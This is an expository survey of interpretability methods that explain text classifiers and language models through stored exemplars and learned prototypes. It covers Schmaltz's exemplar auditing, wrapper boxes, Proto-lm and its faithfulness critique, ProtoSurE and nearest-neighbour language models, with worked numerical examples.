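Most of the gain over the earlier systems comes from BERT, since the version without it barely beat the LSTM with attention. With BERT, narrow and wide filters were equally good at finding sentences with errors, with F₁ scores of about 86, but the narrow filters were better at finding the erroneous words. A classifier's accuracy on whole texts is therefore a poor guide to whether its token scores identify the right words. When Schmaltz trained his network on word labels, it reached an F₀.₅ of 58.7, slightly above the 57.3 of the best earlier system, which also used BERT.

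He then replaced each network's output with the vote of its exemplars. The F₀.₅ scores on the test set were:

| Network | Network alone | One exemplar | Eight exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sentence labels | 45.0 | 43.1 | 47.0 |
| Same, with min-max loss | 46.6 | 44.2 | 48.1 |
| Trained on word labels | 58.7 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

A vote of eight exemplars scored about as well as the network in all three cases, and slightly better in two. The scores can differ only if some predictions differ, so the vote does not copy the network exactly. On development data, the two agreed on at least 94% of words.

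Schmaltz tested two other ways of weighting the eight exemplars. One gave each a weight of 1/8, and the other learned a fixed weight for each rank, from nearest to farthest. On development data, the network trained on sentence labels had an F₀.₅ of 50.5 with equal weights, 47.5 with fixed weights and 48.1 with weights based on distance. With the other two networks, equal weights scored slightly below both alternatives. He chose distance because it ranks the exemplars and adds only one parameter. But if equal weights predict about as well, an auditor shouldn't read much into the difference between a weight of 0.3 and one of 0.2.

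The retrieved examples often make sense. In "There are some informations you have asked me about", the network with the min-max loss flagged "informations", and the nearest exemplar was the same mistake in a training sentence, at distance 34.0. The network missed the error in "are". The nearest exemplar for that word was a correct use of "are", in "there are three things", which is at least consistent with the miss. In another sentence, the network flagged "in" where a learner had left out "the" before "Palace Hotel". The nearest exemplar, at distance 57.0, was "in" from a sentence about staying in log cabins. Both sentences use "in" and are about accommodation, but no article is missing before "log cabins".

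These distances are meaningful only within a particular network. The same two uses of "informations" were only 24.0 apart in the network trained on word labels.

### Accepting a prediction only if its exemplar agrees

A simpler method, which Schmaltz calls exemplar auditing, uses the support set only to reject some of the network's own predictions. Under his basic rule, a positive prediction for a word is accepted only if the network also gave the nearest exemplar a positive score and that exemplar's document is labelled positive. A stricter version requires the exemplar itself to be labelled positive, so it needs word-level labels.

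In the three-exemplar example, the nearest exemplar has a score of 2 and a label of +1, so the program accepts the prediction. Changing that label to −1 would make the program reject it, but the weighted vote would stay positive.

For the network trained on sentence labels, the basic rule raised precision on the exam sentences from 47.7% to 56.8% and lowered recall from 36.7% to 26.7%. F₀.₅ rose slightly, from 45.0 to 46.4. For the other two networks, the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision, and F₀.₅ fell from 46.6 to 44.4 in one and from 58.7 to 53.9 in the other. The rule can only remove positive predictions, so it cannot raise recall.

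Schmaltz checks the exemplar's label and also requires its score to agree. In an earlier draft of the paper, he explains that he does this because the exemplar vector comes from the filters alone, and the score connects it to the linear layer that makes the prediction.

According to the same draft, the approach is not suitable for explaining a model "in the formal sense", because the parameters of neural networks are non-identifiable. The published article adds the weighted vote and describes it as an interpretable substitute for the network. The two positions are compatible because the formula fully describes how the substitute makes its predictions, but not how BERT and the filters make theirs.

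### Editing the support set instead of retraining

A person can change later predictions by correcting a stored label or adding new examples, without changing the network's parameters. To test this, Schmaltz added 2,000 sentences from news articles to the exam test set and treated them all as free of errors. The networks flagged many correct words in the news sentences. He then ran the networks over 50,000 other news sentences and added their tokens to the support set. The table gives F₀.₅ on the mixed test set. The last column uses the stricter rule, which relies on word labels.

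| Method | Sentence labels | Sentence labels, min-max loss | Word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 23.8 | 25.8 | 40.4 |
| Vote, exam sentences stored | 26.3 | 27.0 | 41.0 |
| Vote, exam and news sentences stored | 40.3 | 46.3 | 52.6 |
| Rule, exam sentences stored | 28.7 | 28.1 | 43.4 |
| Rule, exam and news sentences stored | 44.1 | 42.3 | 49.6 |

Retraining was less effective than editing the support set. When Schmaltz retrained the network with sentence labels and included the 50,000 news sentences, it scored only 28.6 on the mixed test set, and its score on the original exam sentences fell from 45.0 to 39.6. He suggests this was probably because the training data now contained far too many correct sentences. Correcting this imbalance might have improved the results, so the comparison doesn't show that editing the support set beats retraining in general. Applying exemplar auditing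 to a retrained network didn't always help either. With the min-max loss, the retrained network scored 33.3 alone but 23.3 under the basic rule, because recall fell to 6.4%.

The test was also favourable to the method because the test set had no real mistakes in news articles. All the added news sentences were labelled "correct", so under the basic rule a flagged word loses its flag whenever its nearest exemplar comes from the news, even if the word is a real mistake. Adding the news also lowered the vote's recall on the exam sentences, from 35.5% to 30.9% for the network trained on sentence labels.

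In the draft, Schmaltz proposes that a developer give users a trained model and let them add their own correct sentences or tell the program to ignore particular exemplars. He also suggests attaching a written explanation to a stored mistake, so that the program can show the explanation whenever a new sentence matches the mistake. Of these proposals, the experiments simulate only the addition of sentences.

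### Sentiment in film reviews

The second set of experiments uses film reviews that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit. The workers made small changes that turned positive reviews negative or the reverse. Schmaltz trained a network on 3,400 unedited reviews, using only each review's label. The network correctly labelled 92.8% of unedited test reviews and 88.7% of edited ones.

He then tested whether the token scores picked out the words that make a review positive. He treated the words in the positive version that differ from the negative version as the correct answer. This standard is rough. For example, one reviewer finds a plot so believable that only a child could "think this could not happen". The worker deleted "not" to make the negative version, so "not" counts as a positive word.

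The table gives word-level F₀.₅ scores, all using the basic rule. The expert edits come from Gardner and colleagues, who had researchers rewrite the same test reviews.

| Method | Unedited reviews | Crowd edits | Expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Network alone | 10.5 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Rule, 1,700 unedited reviews stored | 16.9 | 15.8 | 15.1 |
| Rule, 1,700 edited reviews stored | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.2 |
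| Network trained on unedited and edited reviews, no rule | 20.1 | 22.0 | 21.2 |

Storing edited reviews brings the first network close to the one trained on them. On the unedited and crowd-edited reviews, however, most of the improvement comes from applying the rule, before any new examples are added to the support set. Adding them improves the scores by 1.3 to 3.1 points, the difference between the third and fourth rows. Word labels helped more. When Schmaltz added them to the unedited stored reviews and applied the stricter rule, the scores were 34.7, 28.2 and 25.7.

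The weighted vote also did no worse than the network on this task. The cutoff for counting a score as positive was chosen using 245 reviews with word labels. The network then scored 26.2 on unedited reviews and 22.5 on crowd edits, while the vote of eight exemplars scored 29.5 and 23.5.

Schmaltz also used the token scores to study the dataset. He trained a network to tell unedited reviews from edited ones, and it was right 79.6% of the time. He then added up each word's scores across the development reviews to find which words signalled an edit. "Not" and "bad" were about equally common in both kinds of review, but they counted strongly towards "edited" in the edited reviews and against "unedited" in the unedited ones. Blunt words such as "terrible" and "worst" were also strong signs of an edit. Although the network had trained only on crowd workers' edits, it did nearly as well on experts'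 edits, at 77.8%. Edits meant to isolate the effect of sentiment had therefore introduced other patterns, which a person reading one review at a time would probably miss.

On both tasks, updating the support set requires labelled or known-correct examples of the new kind of text before the model makes its predictions. Schmaltz calls the rewritten model "modestly updatable" and found that reliable prediction on unfamiliar kinds of text remained difficult.

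### Billing codes for hospital notes

Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification*, adapted the method to documents that need several labels at once. The task is to assign ICD-9 codes, which hospitals use mainly for billing, to discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public research database. The smaller version of the task has 50 codes, with about six per note, and the full version has 8,921, with about 18 per note.

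The network gives every token a separate score for every code. It uses ordinary word embeddings because frozen BERT vectors made the results much worse, almost certainly because the notes are so unlike BERT's training text. These embeddings don't depend on context, so Schmaltz and Beam use filters that cover up to five words. They average the filter outputs around a token and attach the max-pooled values of the whole note to make an exemplar vector, which has 6,200 numbers in the 50-code version. To save space, they store only the highest-scoring token of a note for each code that the note has or the network predicts.

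The program does not look for the nearest exemplars of any kind. For each predicted code, it finds the nearest stored token in each of four groups:

- notes that have the code and for which the network predicted it
- notes that have the code but for which the network missed it
- notes for which the network predicted the code wrongly
- notes that don't have the code and for which the network didn't predict it

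It then turns the four distances into shares that sum to one, using the vote's exponential weighting with τ = 1. In one test note, the network predicted the code for high blood pressure from the abbreviation "htn". The nearest exemplar was "htn" in a correctly coded note, with a share of 0.604, compared with 0.25 if all four distances were equal.

A less clear case was a note that listed haemodialysis. The nearest exemplar was "ij", an abbreviation for the internal jugular vein, in a note without a haemodialysis code. That exemplar's share was 0.381, compared with 0.263 for the nearest correctly coded one. The word after "ij" was "cvvhd", a continuous form of dialysis, which helps explain the match. Schmaltz and Beam would send such a case to a person for review. They add that a non-specialist can't always tell whether a mismatch comes from the coding rules or from a mistake in the labels.

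The network was competitive with earlier systems. On the 50-code task, 65.4% of its top five codes per note were correct, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier system. On the full task, 69.7% of its top eight codes per note were correct, compared with 69.0% and 70.9% for two versions of an earlier system. It did worse than both versions on F₁ averaged over all codes, scoring 4.0 compared with their 8.6 and 8.8. This average counts rare codes as much as common ones, and no system handled the rare ones well.

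Schmaltz and Beam also replaced the score of each predicted code with the stored score of its nearest exemplar. On the 50-code task, F₁ over all predictions fell only from 66.3 to 64.3, so an exemplar usually had the same predicted code as the new note. They then accepted a code only if the nearest exemplar came from a note that the network had coded correctly, and added a minimum share for that exemplar:

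| Condition for accepting a code | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 58.6 |
| Nearest exemplar correctly coded | 78.4 | 50.1 |
| Same, with a share above 0.4 | 87.1 | 20.8 |
| Same, with a share above 0.6 | 98.4 | 1.8 |

The relative distances help identify which predictions are right, but the strictest setting finds fewer than one in fifty of the true codes. Schmaltz and Beam intend the exemplars to help people check codes, but their experiments measure only automatic scores, not whether coders work better with exemplars. The search is slower than an ordinary prediction, and they found it practical only when the distances were computed on a graphics processor. They don't expect exemplars to make a good classifier much more accurate on familiar text, and point out that a large improvement would mean the exemplars were no longer faithful to the model.

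## Classifiers that predict from stored examples or prototypes

Schmaltz trains his weighted vote to copy an existing classifier, so its exemplars explain that classifier only to the extent that the copy is accurate. A developer can avoid this problem by using a classifier that predicts directly from the examples, because the explanation then describes the classifier in use. But this classifier may make different predictions from the network it replaces, so it has to be accurate in its own right.

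### Wrapper boxes

Su and colleagues build such classifiers on top of language models and call them wrapper boxes. They fine-tune a language model on a labelled task, run the training texts through it, and average the token vectors from just before the final layer into one vector per text. They then drop the final layer and fit one of three older kinds of classifier to the vectors:

- K-NN takes a vote among the nearest training texts.
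- A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the vector, such as whether its fifth entry is above 0.3. Each path of answers ends in a group of training texts, called a leaf, and the tree predicts the leaf's most common label.
- K-means sorts the training texts into clusters of nearby vectors, here one cluster per class. A new text gets the majority label of the cluster with the nearest centre.

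A cluster centre is a simple prototype, so the explanation has to show texts from the cluster.

Su and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. ToxiGen has 9,900 statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote and people rated for toxicity. About three in four are harmless. E-SNLI has 569,000 pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three language models from around the time of BERT or slightly later.

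| Task and language model | Original | K-NN | Decision tree | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, BART-large | 80.9 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 79.9 |
| ToxiGen, DeBERTa-large | 82.8 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| ToxiGen, Flan-T5-large | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| E-SNLI, BART-large | 90.3 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| E-SNLI, DeBERTa-large | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| E-SNLI, Flan-T5-large | 90.9 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 90.7 |

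K-means makes every prediction from only two or three cluster centres, yet it loses at most 2.8 points because fine-tuning has already grouped the texts by label.

The examples faithfully explain the wrapper's predictions but not the original network's, and the two classifiers often disagree. On ToxiGen, the decision tree was only 0.2 points less accurate than DeBERTa, but it caught 62% of the toxic statements, while DeBERTa caught 74%. For someone who moderates toxic speech, that gap matters more than the similar accuracy. Since about a quarter of the statements are toxic, the tree made more errors than DeBERTa on toxic statements, equal to about 3% of the test set, and fewer errors on harmless ones, by nearly the same amount. The two classifiers therefore disagree on at least 5% of the test set.

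Su and colleagues also used vectors from four larger language models with seven or eight billion parameters, this time without fine-tuning. The wrappers did much better than the language models themselves, but they had an advantage because they learn from labelled examples of the task.

### How many examples to show

A wrapper's explanation is complete only if it includes every example the wrapper used. K-NN with a small K can meet this condition, but a leaf or a cluster may contain thousands of texts. A developer can show a few of them, which makes the explanation incomplete, or build a classifier that uses fewer examples, which may reduce accuracy.

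If a K-NN wrapper uses more neighbours than it shows, the majority label among those shown may contradict the prediction. Su and colleagues suggest showing nearby neighbours whose majority label matches the prediction. This makes the explanation look more coherent, but it can hide that the closest examples had a different label, which a person checking the prediction would want to know.

### Which training examples would have to go

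The wrapper predicts directly from training examples, so a program can search for a set of them whose removal would change a prediction that someone wants to contest.

Suppose the five training statements nearest to a new one are labeled toxic, toxic, harmless, toxic and harmless, in order of distance. With K = 3, the vote is two to one for "toxic". Removing the nearest statement does not change the vote, because the fourth statement, which is also toxic, replaces it. Removing the two nearest leaves harmless, toxic and harmless, so the prediction changes to "harmless".

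Su and colleagues' program works in a similar way. It removes training examples with the predicted label in batches, starting with the closest, until the prediction changes. It then looks for a smaller set among those removed. Su and colleagues compared the results with two methods by Yang and colleagues (2023), which estimate how removing training examples would affect a linear classifier. The table includes the faster of the two.

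| Classifier, using DeBERTa's vectors | ToxiGen: predictions flipped (%) | Median number removed | E-SNLI: predictions flipped (%) | Median number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-NN | 100 | 211 | 100 | 77.5 |
| K-means | 100 | 6,377 | 100 | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12.0 | 24 | 3.2 | 89 |
| Linear classifier, Yang and colleagues' method | 27.1 | 51 | 0.4 | 76,446.5 |

The search succeeds every time with K-NN because the program can keep removing examples from the whole training set. With a decision tree, it can remove examples from only one leaf, which is rarely enough. Yang and colleagues designed their method for two classes, which probably explains why it fails on e-SNLI.

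Even the K-NN sets are large for a person who wants to contest a decision, since few people could argue that 211 examples should all be removed. The result also holds only while the vectors stay fixed. Su and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on all the training examples and did not retrain it after removing some. If a court ordered a company to delete the 211 examples and retrain the whole system, all the vectors would change, and the prediction might or might not flip.

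### Prototype networks for text

A wrapper takes its vectors from a network trained with an ordinary final layer, whereas a prototype network learns its prototypes during training, often together with the layers that produce the vectors. ProtoPNet (Chen et al., 2019), which compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, made the design popular for images. ProSeNet (Ming et al., 2019) applied prototypes to sequences, including text.

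Das and colleagues followed in 2022 with ProtoTEx, which they used to detect propaganda. ProtoTEx adds two terms to the usual classification loss. One pulls each prototype towards at least one training text, and the other pulls each training text towards at least one prototype. The network learns which prototypes count towards which class. Later designs also put prototypes into models that generate text.

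Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, give each class its own set of prototypes. Their network classifies a text in four steps:

1. A language model such as BERT computes a vector for each token.
2. An attention layer gives each token a weight, and the weighted sum of the token vectors becomes the text's representation S.
3. The prototype layer computes the similarity between S and every prototype as the inverse of their Euclidean distance.
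4. A linear layer multiplies each similarity by a weight for each class and adds up the results. Softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

The final layer therefore receives only the similarities, and the score of each class is an exact sum of contributions from the prototypes.

### An example with two prototypes

For example, a film review might have S = (2, 1), with a positive prototype at (2, 2) and a negative prototype at (−2, 1). The class weights are 1 from a prototype to its own class and −0.5 to any other class, the values with which Xie and colleagues start training.

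| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Added to "positive" | Added to "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Negative | 4 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 0.875 | −0.25 |

Softmax gives "positive" a probability of about 0.75, mostly because the review is close to the positive prototype.

During training, Xie and colleagues minimise

λ₀ × classification loss + λ₁ × cohesion loss + λ₂ × separation loss

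where the three λs are positive and sum to one. The cohesion loss is the average squared distance from a text to the q farthest prototypes of its own class, so it draws those prototypes closer. The separation loss is minus the average squared distance to the q nearest prototypes of other classes, so it pushes those away. The developer chooses q.

With one prototype per class, q is 1. The cohesion loss for the review is 1² = 1, and the separation loss is −4² = −16. The classification loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.28. With the λs that worked best for film-review sentences (0.2, 0.4 and 0.4), the total loss is about −5.9.

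These losses can move a prototype away from the texts it is meant to represent. Suppose there is also a negative review at (−2, 1), exactly where the negative prototype lies. Moving the prototype to (−3, 1) raises the negative review's cohesion loss from 0 to 1 but lowers the positive review's separation loss from −16 to −25. The sum falls by 8, and it keeps falling by 8 with each further unit the prototype moves in that direction, without limit, so a low loss does not require a prototype to lie close to any real text. The classification loss and the limited length of training may restrain this drift, and networks with many prototypes behave less simply.

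After training, a program matches each prototype to the closest training text of the same class, and that text represents the prototype in explanations. Xie and colleagues call this step projection, although it doesn't change the prototype itself.

### How well Proto-lm predicts and explains

Proto-lm is about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned models. With RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, it scored 96.5% on film-review sentences, compared with 96.4% for the ordinary model. On a small dataset about whether one sentence implies another, it scored 88.6%, compared with 86.6%. Across seven standard tasks, it trailed the ordinary model by at most 0.9 points. Most of the scores for ordinary models come from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect how each team trained its models.

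The explanations are less compact than the two-prototype example suggests. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy generally rose until the network had about 1,000 prototypes, and many of these can have the same nearest training text. The proportion of prototypes with a nearest text of their own was highest at q = 1 and fell sharply at larger values of q, while accuracy rose slightly.

Xie and colleagues tested whether people could predict the model's output from its explanations. For each of two tasks, they showed three crowd workers 50 examples, each with the five most similar prototypes. The workers predicted the model's output correctly 90.0% of the time for film-review sentences and 92.0% of the time for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Their accuracy was 87.3% and 90.3% with word-importance scores from LIME, a widely used method, and 42.3% and 48.7% with randomly chosen prototypes.

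Prototypes beat LIME by about four of 150 answers on the first task and fewer on the second, which is weak evidence that they are better. The test also has a problem, because the model is usually right, so workers who ignored the explanation and judged the text themselves would often match the model's prediction. The low scores with random prototypes show that workers did pay attention to the examples, and that irrelevant ones misled them.

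### The argument that these networks are not faithful

In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (2025), Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues argue that the explanations from Proto-lm and ProtoTEx do not accurately reflect how these networks reach their predictions. They find one fault in how the networks choose which prototypes to show and another in how the networks turn a prototype into text. The authors include all three creators of Proto-lm.

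The networks select the prototypes closest to the input, but a prototype's effect on the prediction also depends on its weight in the final layer. Suppose a second positive prototype has a similarity of 0.5 to the film review and a trained weight of 4. It adds 2 to the positive score, while the closer prototype adds 1. An explanation based on closeness would still rank the closer one first. This mistake disappears if all the prototypes of a class have equal weights, as they do when Proto-lm's training starts, so it matters more the further the weights move apart.

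Negative weights make the choice even harder. A network can predict "positive" largely because the review is far from prototypes that would count against that class, and a list of similar prototypes would not show this.

Using projection to turn prototypes into text makes the explanation inaccurate, because the network computes with the prototype's vector while the reader sees a training text with a different vector, which plays no part in the prediction. In the two-prototype example, suppose the training text nearest to the positive prototype lies at (2, 3). Its similarity to the review is 0.5, but the network used the prototype's similarity of 1. The explanation therefore makes the review look twice as similar to the text as it is.

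Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and the vector of its text for both networks on two tasks, one with film reviews in five grades and one with abstracts of cancer research. The distance was above zero for every prototype, which confirms that the prototypes differ from their texts but doesn't show how much the difference affects predictions. A researcher could test that by replacing each prototype with its text's vector and counting how many predictions change.

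The argument also undermines a test in the original Proto-lm paper. Xie and colleagues switched off the most similar prototypes and found that the model's confidence fell, which they took as evidence of faithfulness. But they removed prototype vectors, while the explanation consists of texts. The test therefore shows that the prototypes affect the prediction, but not that the texts explain it faithfully.

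### A remedy and its effect on accuracy

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose a remedy called Faithful Alignment, which makes three changes:

- The explanation ranks prototypes by weight times similarity.
- The final layer has no negative weights. In Proto-lm, this means setting every weight between a prototype and another class to zero.
- After training, each prototype moves to the vector of its nearest training text.

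These changes affect the model as well as its explanation. In the two-prototype example, moving the positive prototype to (2, 3) lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.75 to 0.59. Setting both −0.5 weights to zero lowers it further, to 0.56.

The table shows the effect on accuracy for three networks: Proto-lm, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient. Van Aken and colleagues built ProtoPatient in 2022 to predict diagnoses from clinical notes, and it has one prototype per class. Koulogeorge and colleagues built Proto-lm and ProtoTEx on five language models and ProtoPatient on three, using up to five tasks.

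| Network | Average change in accuracy (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-lm | +0.7 | 5.5 |
| ProtoTEx | −2.9 | 14.5 |
| ProtoPatient | +0.6 | 4.1 |

Koulogeorge and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not drop significantly. This is reasonable as an average for Proto-lm and ProtoPatient, but it understates the loss for ProtoTEx, whose accuracy fell from 77.6% to 63.1% in the worst case. They suspect that ProtoTEx loses accuracy because its prototypes have no fixed class, so the nearest text may belong to the wrong class. ProtoTEx's accuracy mostly changed little with the two newer language models, ELECTRA and Llama-2-7b.

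An aligned prototype has the vector of an actual training text, so it is also an exemplar. With aligned prototypes, the network predicts by a weighted vote of exemplars, but unlike K-NN it uses the same exemplars for every input. Alignment makes this vote faithful, but Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain the language model that turns texts into vectors.

### Which prototypes are enough to guarantee a prediction

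Even a list of the right prototypes may leave out something that the prediction depends on. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with a network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, and an activation measures how strongly each one appears in the image:

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
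|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. ProtoPNet's usual explanation lists the prototypes with the highest activations, so the shortest version would be "royal beak, 8". If the two emperor activations were 6 and 7, the royal beak would still have the highest activation, but the network would predict "emperor", by 137 to 115.

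An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the network's internal representation that guarantees the same prediction for every input where they hold. In this example, adding the neck patch's activation of 3 to the list is enough. The other activations must then lie between 0 and 3, so royal wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case. The added prototype is evidence for the other class, and the guarantee depends on knowing how weak that evidence is. Soria and colleagues find such sets by adding prototypes one at a time until no other class can win. They can also use the distance to one prototype to limit the possible distances to others. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cosine and other similarity measures. Both papers test only image classifiers, but listing the highest activations first works with any similarity measure, so the method could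 also be applied to text.

### ProtoSurE: explaining a large language model with sentence prototypes

Prototype networks replace the original classifier, so they don't help explain a label from a large language model that is already in use. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, therefore train a prototype-based surrogate, ProtoSurE, to reproduce the language model's labels. Training uses texts labeled by the language model and requires no human labels.

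ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks. An encoder separate from the language model under study turns each sentence into a vector. ProtoSurE compares this vector with every prototype by cosine similarity, multiplies the similarities by class weights, and adds the results for all sentences. The prototypes start as cluster centres of training sentences and usually change during training. Each prototype is assigned the text of its nearest training sentence.

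In Wei and colleagues' example, a hotel review says that the room was spotless, the staff were helpful and the breakfast exceeded expectations. The sentences match prototypes about cleanliness, service and food:

| Sentence about | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Staff | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

These contributions add up to 2.02, compared with a score of 0.45 for "negative". The example shows only the strongest prototype for each sentence, although all the prototypes affect the score.

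The main term of the training loss penalises ProtoSurE for giving a low probability to the language model's label. Two smaller terms encourage every prototype to match at least one training sentence and discourage prototypes from overlapping. Wei and colleagues also use word-importance scores from the language model to guide how much each token contributes to its sentence vector.

### How closely ProtoSurE follows the language model

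Output agreement is the share of texts that ProtoSurE and the language model label the same way. It averaged 89.6% over four language models and four datasets. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports the following figures in per cent. DBPedia consists of encyclopedia entries, and the complaints are about financial products. Both datasets have four categories.

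| Language model | Film reviews | Hotel reviews | DBPedia | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5 | 98.4 | 91.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 90.7 | 70.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 98.6 | 94.7 | 87.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7 | 98.7 | 87.0 | 84.4 |

On DBPedia, ProtoSurE's label differs from the smallest language model's three times in ten. In those cases, its explanation supports a label that the language model did not choose, so a user should at least check that the two labels match.

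High agreement is also easier to reach on simple tasks. If a language model and a surrogate both label nearly every hotel review correctly, they will agree on nearly every review even if they work in entirely different ways.

Wei and colleagues tried five encoders and took the narrow range in average agreement, from 88.8% to 89.5%, as a sign of robustness. But different encoders can place different sentences close together, so surrogates with almost the same agreement could offer different explanations. We can't tell from agreement alone which explanation fits the language model best. ProtoSurE's only information about the language model's inner workings is the word-importance scores, and including them raised agreement by less than one percentage point.

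The other tests compare ProtoSurE with four methods that score the importance of words: SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and DeepLIFT. Wei and colleagues averaged the word scores within each sentence, then removed sentences and measured the effect on the language model's output. In the earlier version, removing ProtoSurE's top-ranked sentence changed the model's label 18.7% of the time, compared with 15.8% for Integrated Gradients, the best of the other four. On hotel reviews with GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, the figures were 19.7% for ProtoSurE and 18.8% for SHAP.

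These tests show that ProtoSurE is somewhat better at finding sentences that matter to the language model, but they don't test the prototypes. Even if removing the sentence about the spotless room changes the label, that doesn't show that the language model groups it with other sentences about cleanliness. None of the four methods predicts labels, so comparing ProtoSurE with them can't show whether its agreement is unusually high. A plain linear classifier trained on the same sentence vectors would have been a useful comparison.

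ProtoSurE needs little training data. For Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, agreement was 96.5% with 128 training texts and 98.4% with 1,024. Adding prototypes also helps, up to a point. In the earlier version, agreement on the same task rose from 96.7% with 10 prototypes to 98.0% with 40, but only to 98.2% with 100.

Wei and colleagues describe the explanations as easy to understand, but support this with worked examples, not ratings from readers. They also point out that ProtoSurE ignores sentence order and relies on each sentence making sense alone. In a review that says "I expected a dirty room. I was wrong.", the first sentence would probably match a prototype about dirty rooms, and the way ProtoSurE adds up its scores would not let the second sentence reverse that match.

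## Prototypes in models that generate text

The classifiers described so far assign each text one label from a short list. A language model that generates text instead predicts one token at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The next token serves as the label, so any text can provide labelled examples without human annotation.

### One explanation for every token

*You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) explains that a sequence of n words gives n − 1 stored examples, each pairing the words so far with the next word. "This movie is great" gives three, the last of which pairs "This movie is" with "great". WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, gives a support set of 103 million entries. If each entry has a vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers, the vectors alone fill about 420 gigabytes.

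The labels are also harder to read as evidence. In a classifier, an exemplar with a different label counts against the prediction, but in generated text a different next word may just be another good way to continue. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a passage about a mushroom that ends "In age, it", where the next word is "develops". The closest stored passages, also about fungi, continue with "develops", "generally", "has" and "can", and get almost equal weights. None of these words is a mistake, so an auditor learns little by counting how many exemplars agree.

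Explaining every token also produces a lot to read. With eight exemplars per token, a 200-token answer comes with 1,600 texts, and many of them explain tokens that nobody would question, such as "of" after "because". Each explanation also covers only the choice of one token given the earlier ones. If a model starts its answer with "No", the exemplars for the rest of the answer mostly show how texts continue after a "No", but a reader probably wants to know why the model didn't write "Yes".

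### The nearest-neighbour language model

Khandelwal and colleagues ran the training text once through a trained language model with 247 million parameters, leaving its weights unchanged. For every position, they stored the model's representation of the preceding words and the word that came next. This datastore is a support set for next-word prediction.

To predict the next word, a program finds the K stored contexts closest to the new one and computes

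p_KNN(y) = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

where i runs over the retrieved contexts followed by the word y, j runs over all K of them, and d is the squared Euclidean distance. A word that follows none of the retrieved contexts gets a probability of zero. The final prediction mixes this with the language model's own probability:

p(y) = λ p_KNN(y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y)

Suppose the new text ends with "Bizet's" and K = 3:

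| Word after the stored context | Squared distance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Carmen | 1.51 | 0.30 |
| opera | 1.92 | 0.20 |

Here p_KNN for "Carmen" is 0.8. If the language model alone gives "Carmen" a probability of 0.1 and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. The retrieved examples explain the 0.20 that comes from retrieval. The other 0.075 comes from the language model's ordinary output layer and has no exemplars to explain it.

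The exemplars may even have nothing to do with the predicted word. If the language model gives 0.6 to "music", which follows none of the three contexts, the mixture gives it 0.45, and "music" ranks above "Carmen". With λ at 0.25, retrieval can add at most 0.25 to any word's probability. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a sentence about Anzac Day is almost a copy of a training sentence. Retrieval gives the correct next word a probability of 0.995 and the language model gives it 0.025, but the mixture with λ = 0.25 gives it only about 0.27.

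Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103, where retrieval reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is lower for better models, and a model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that the mixture improves the prediction of a word only when p_KNN is higher than p_LM for that word. This happens more often on text unlike the model's training data. When Khandelwal and colleagues applied a model trained on Wikipedia to books, with other books in the datastore, the best λ was 0.65, so the exemplars accounted for more of the prediction, and perplexity fell from 34.84 to 20.47.

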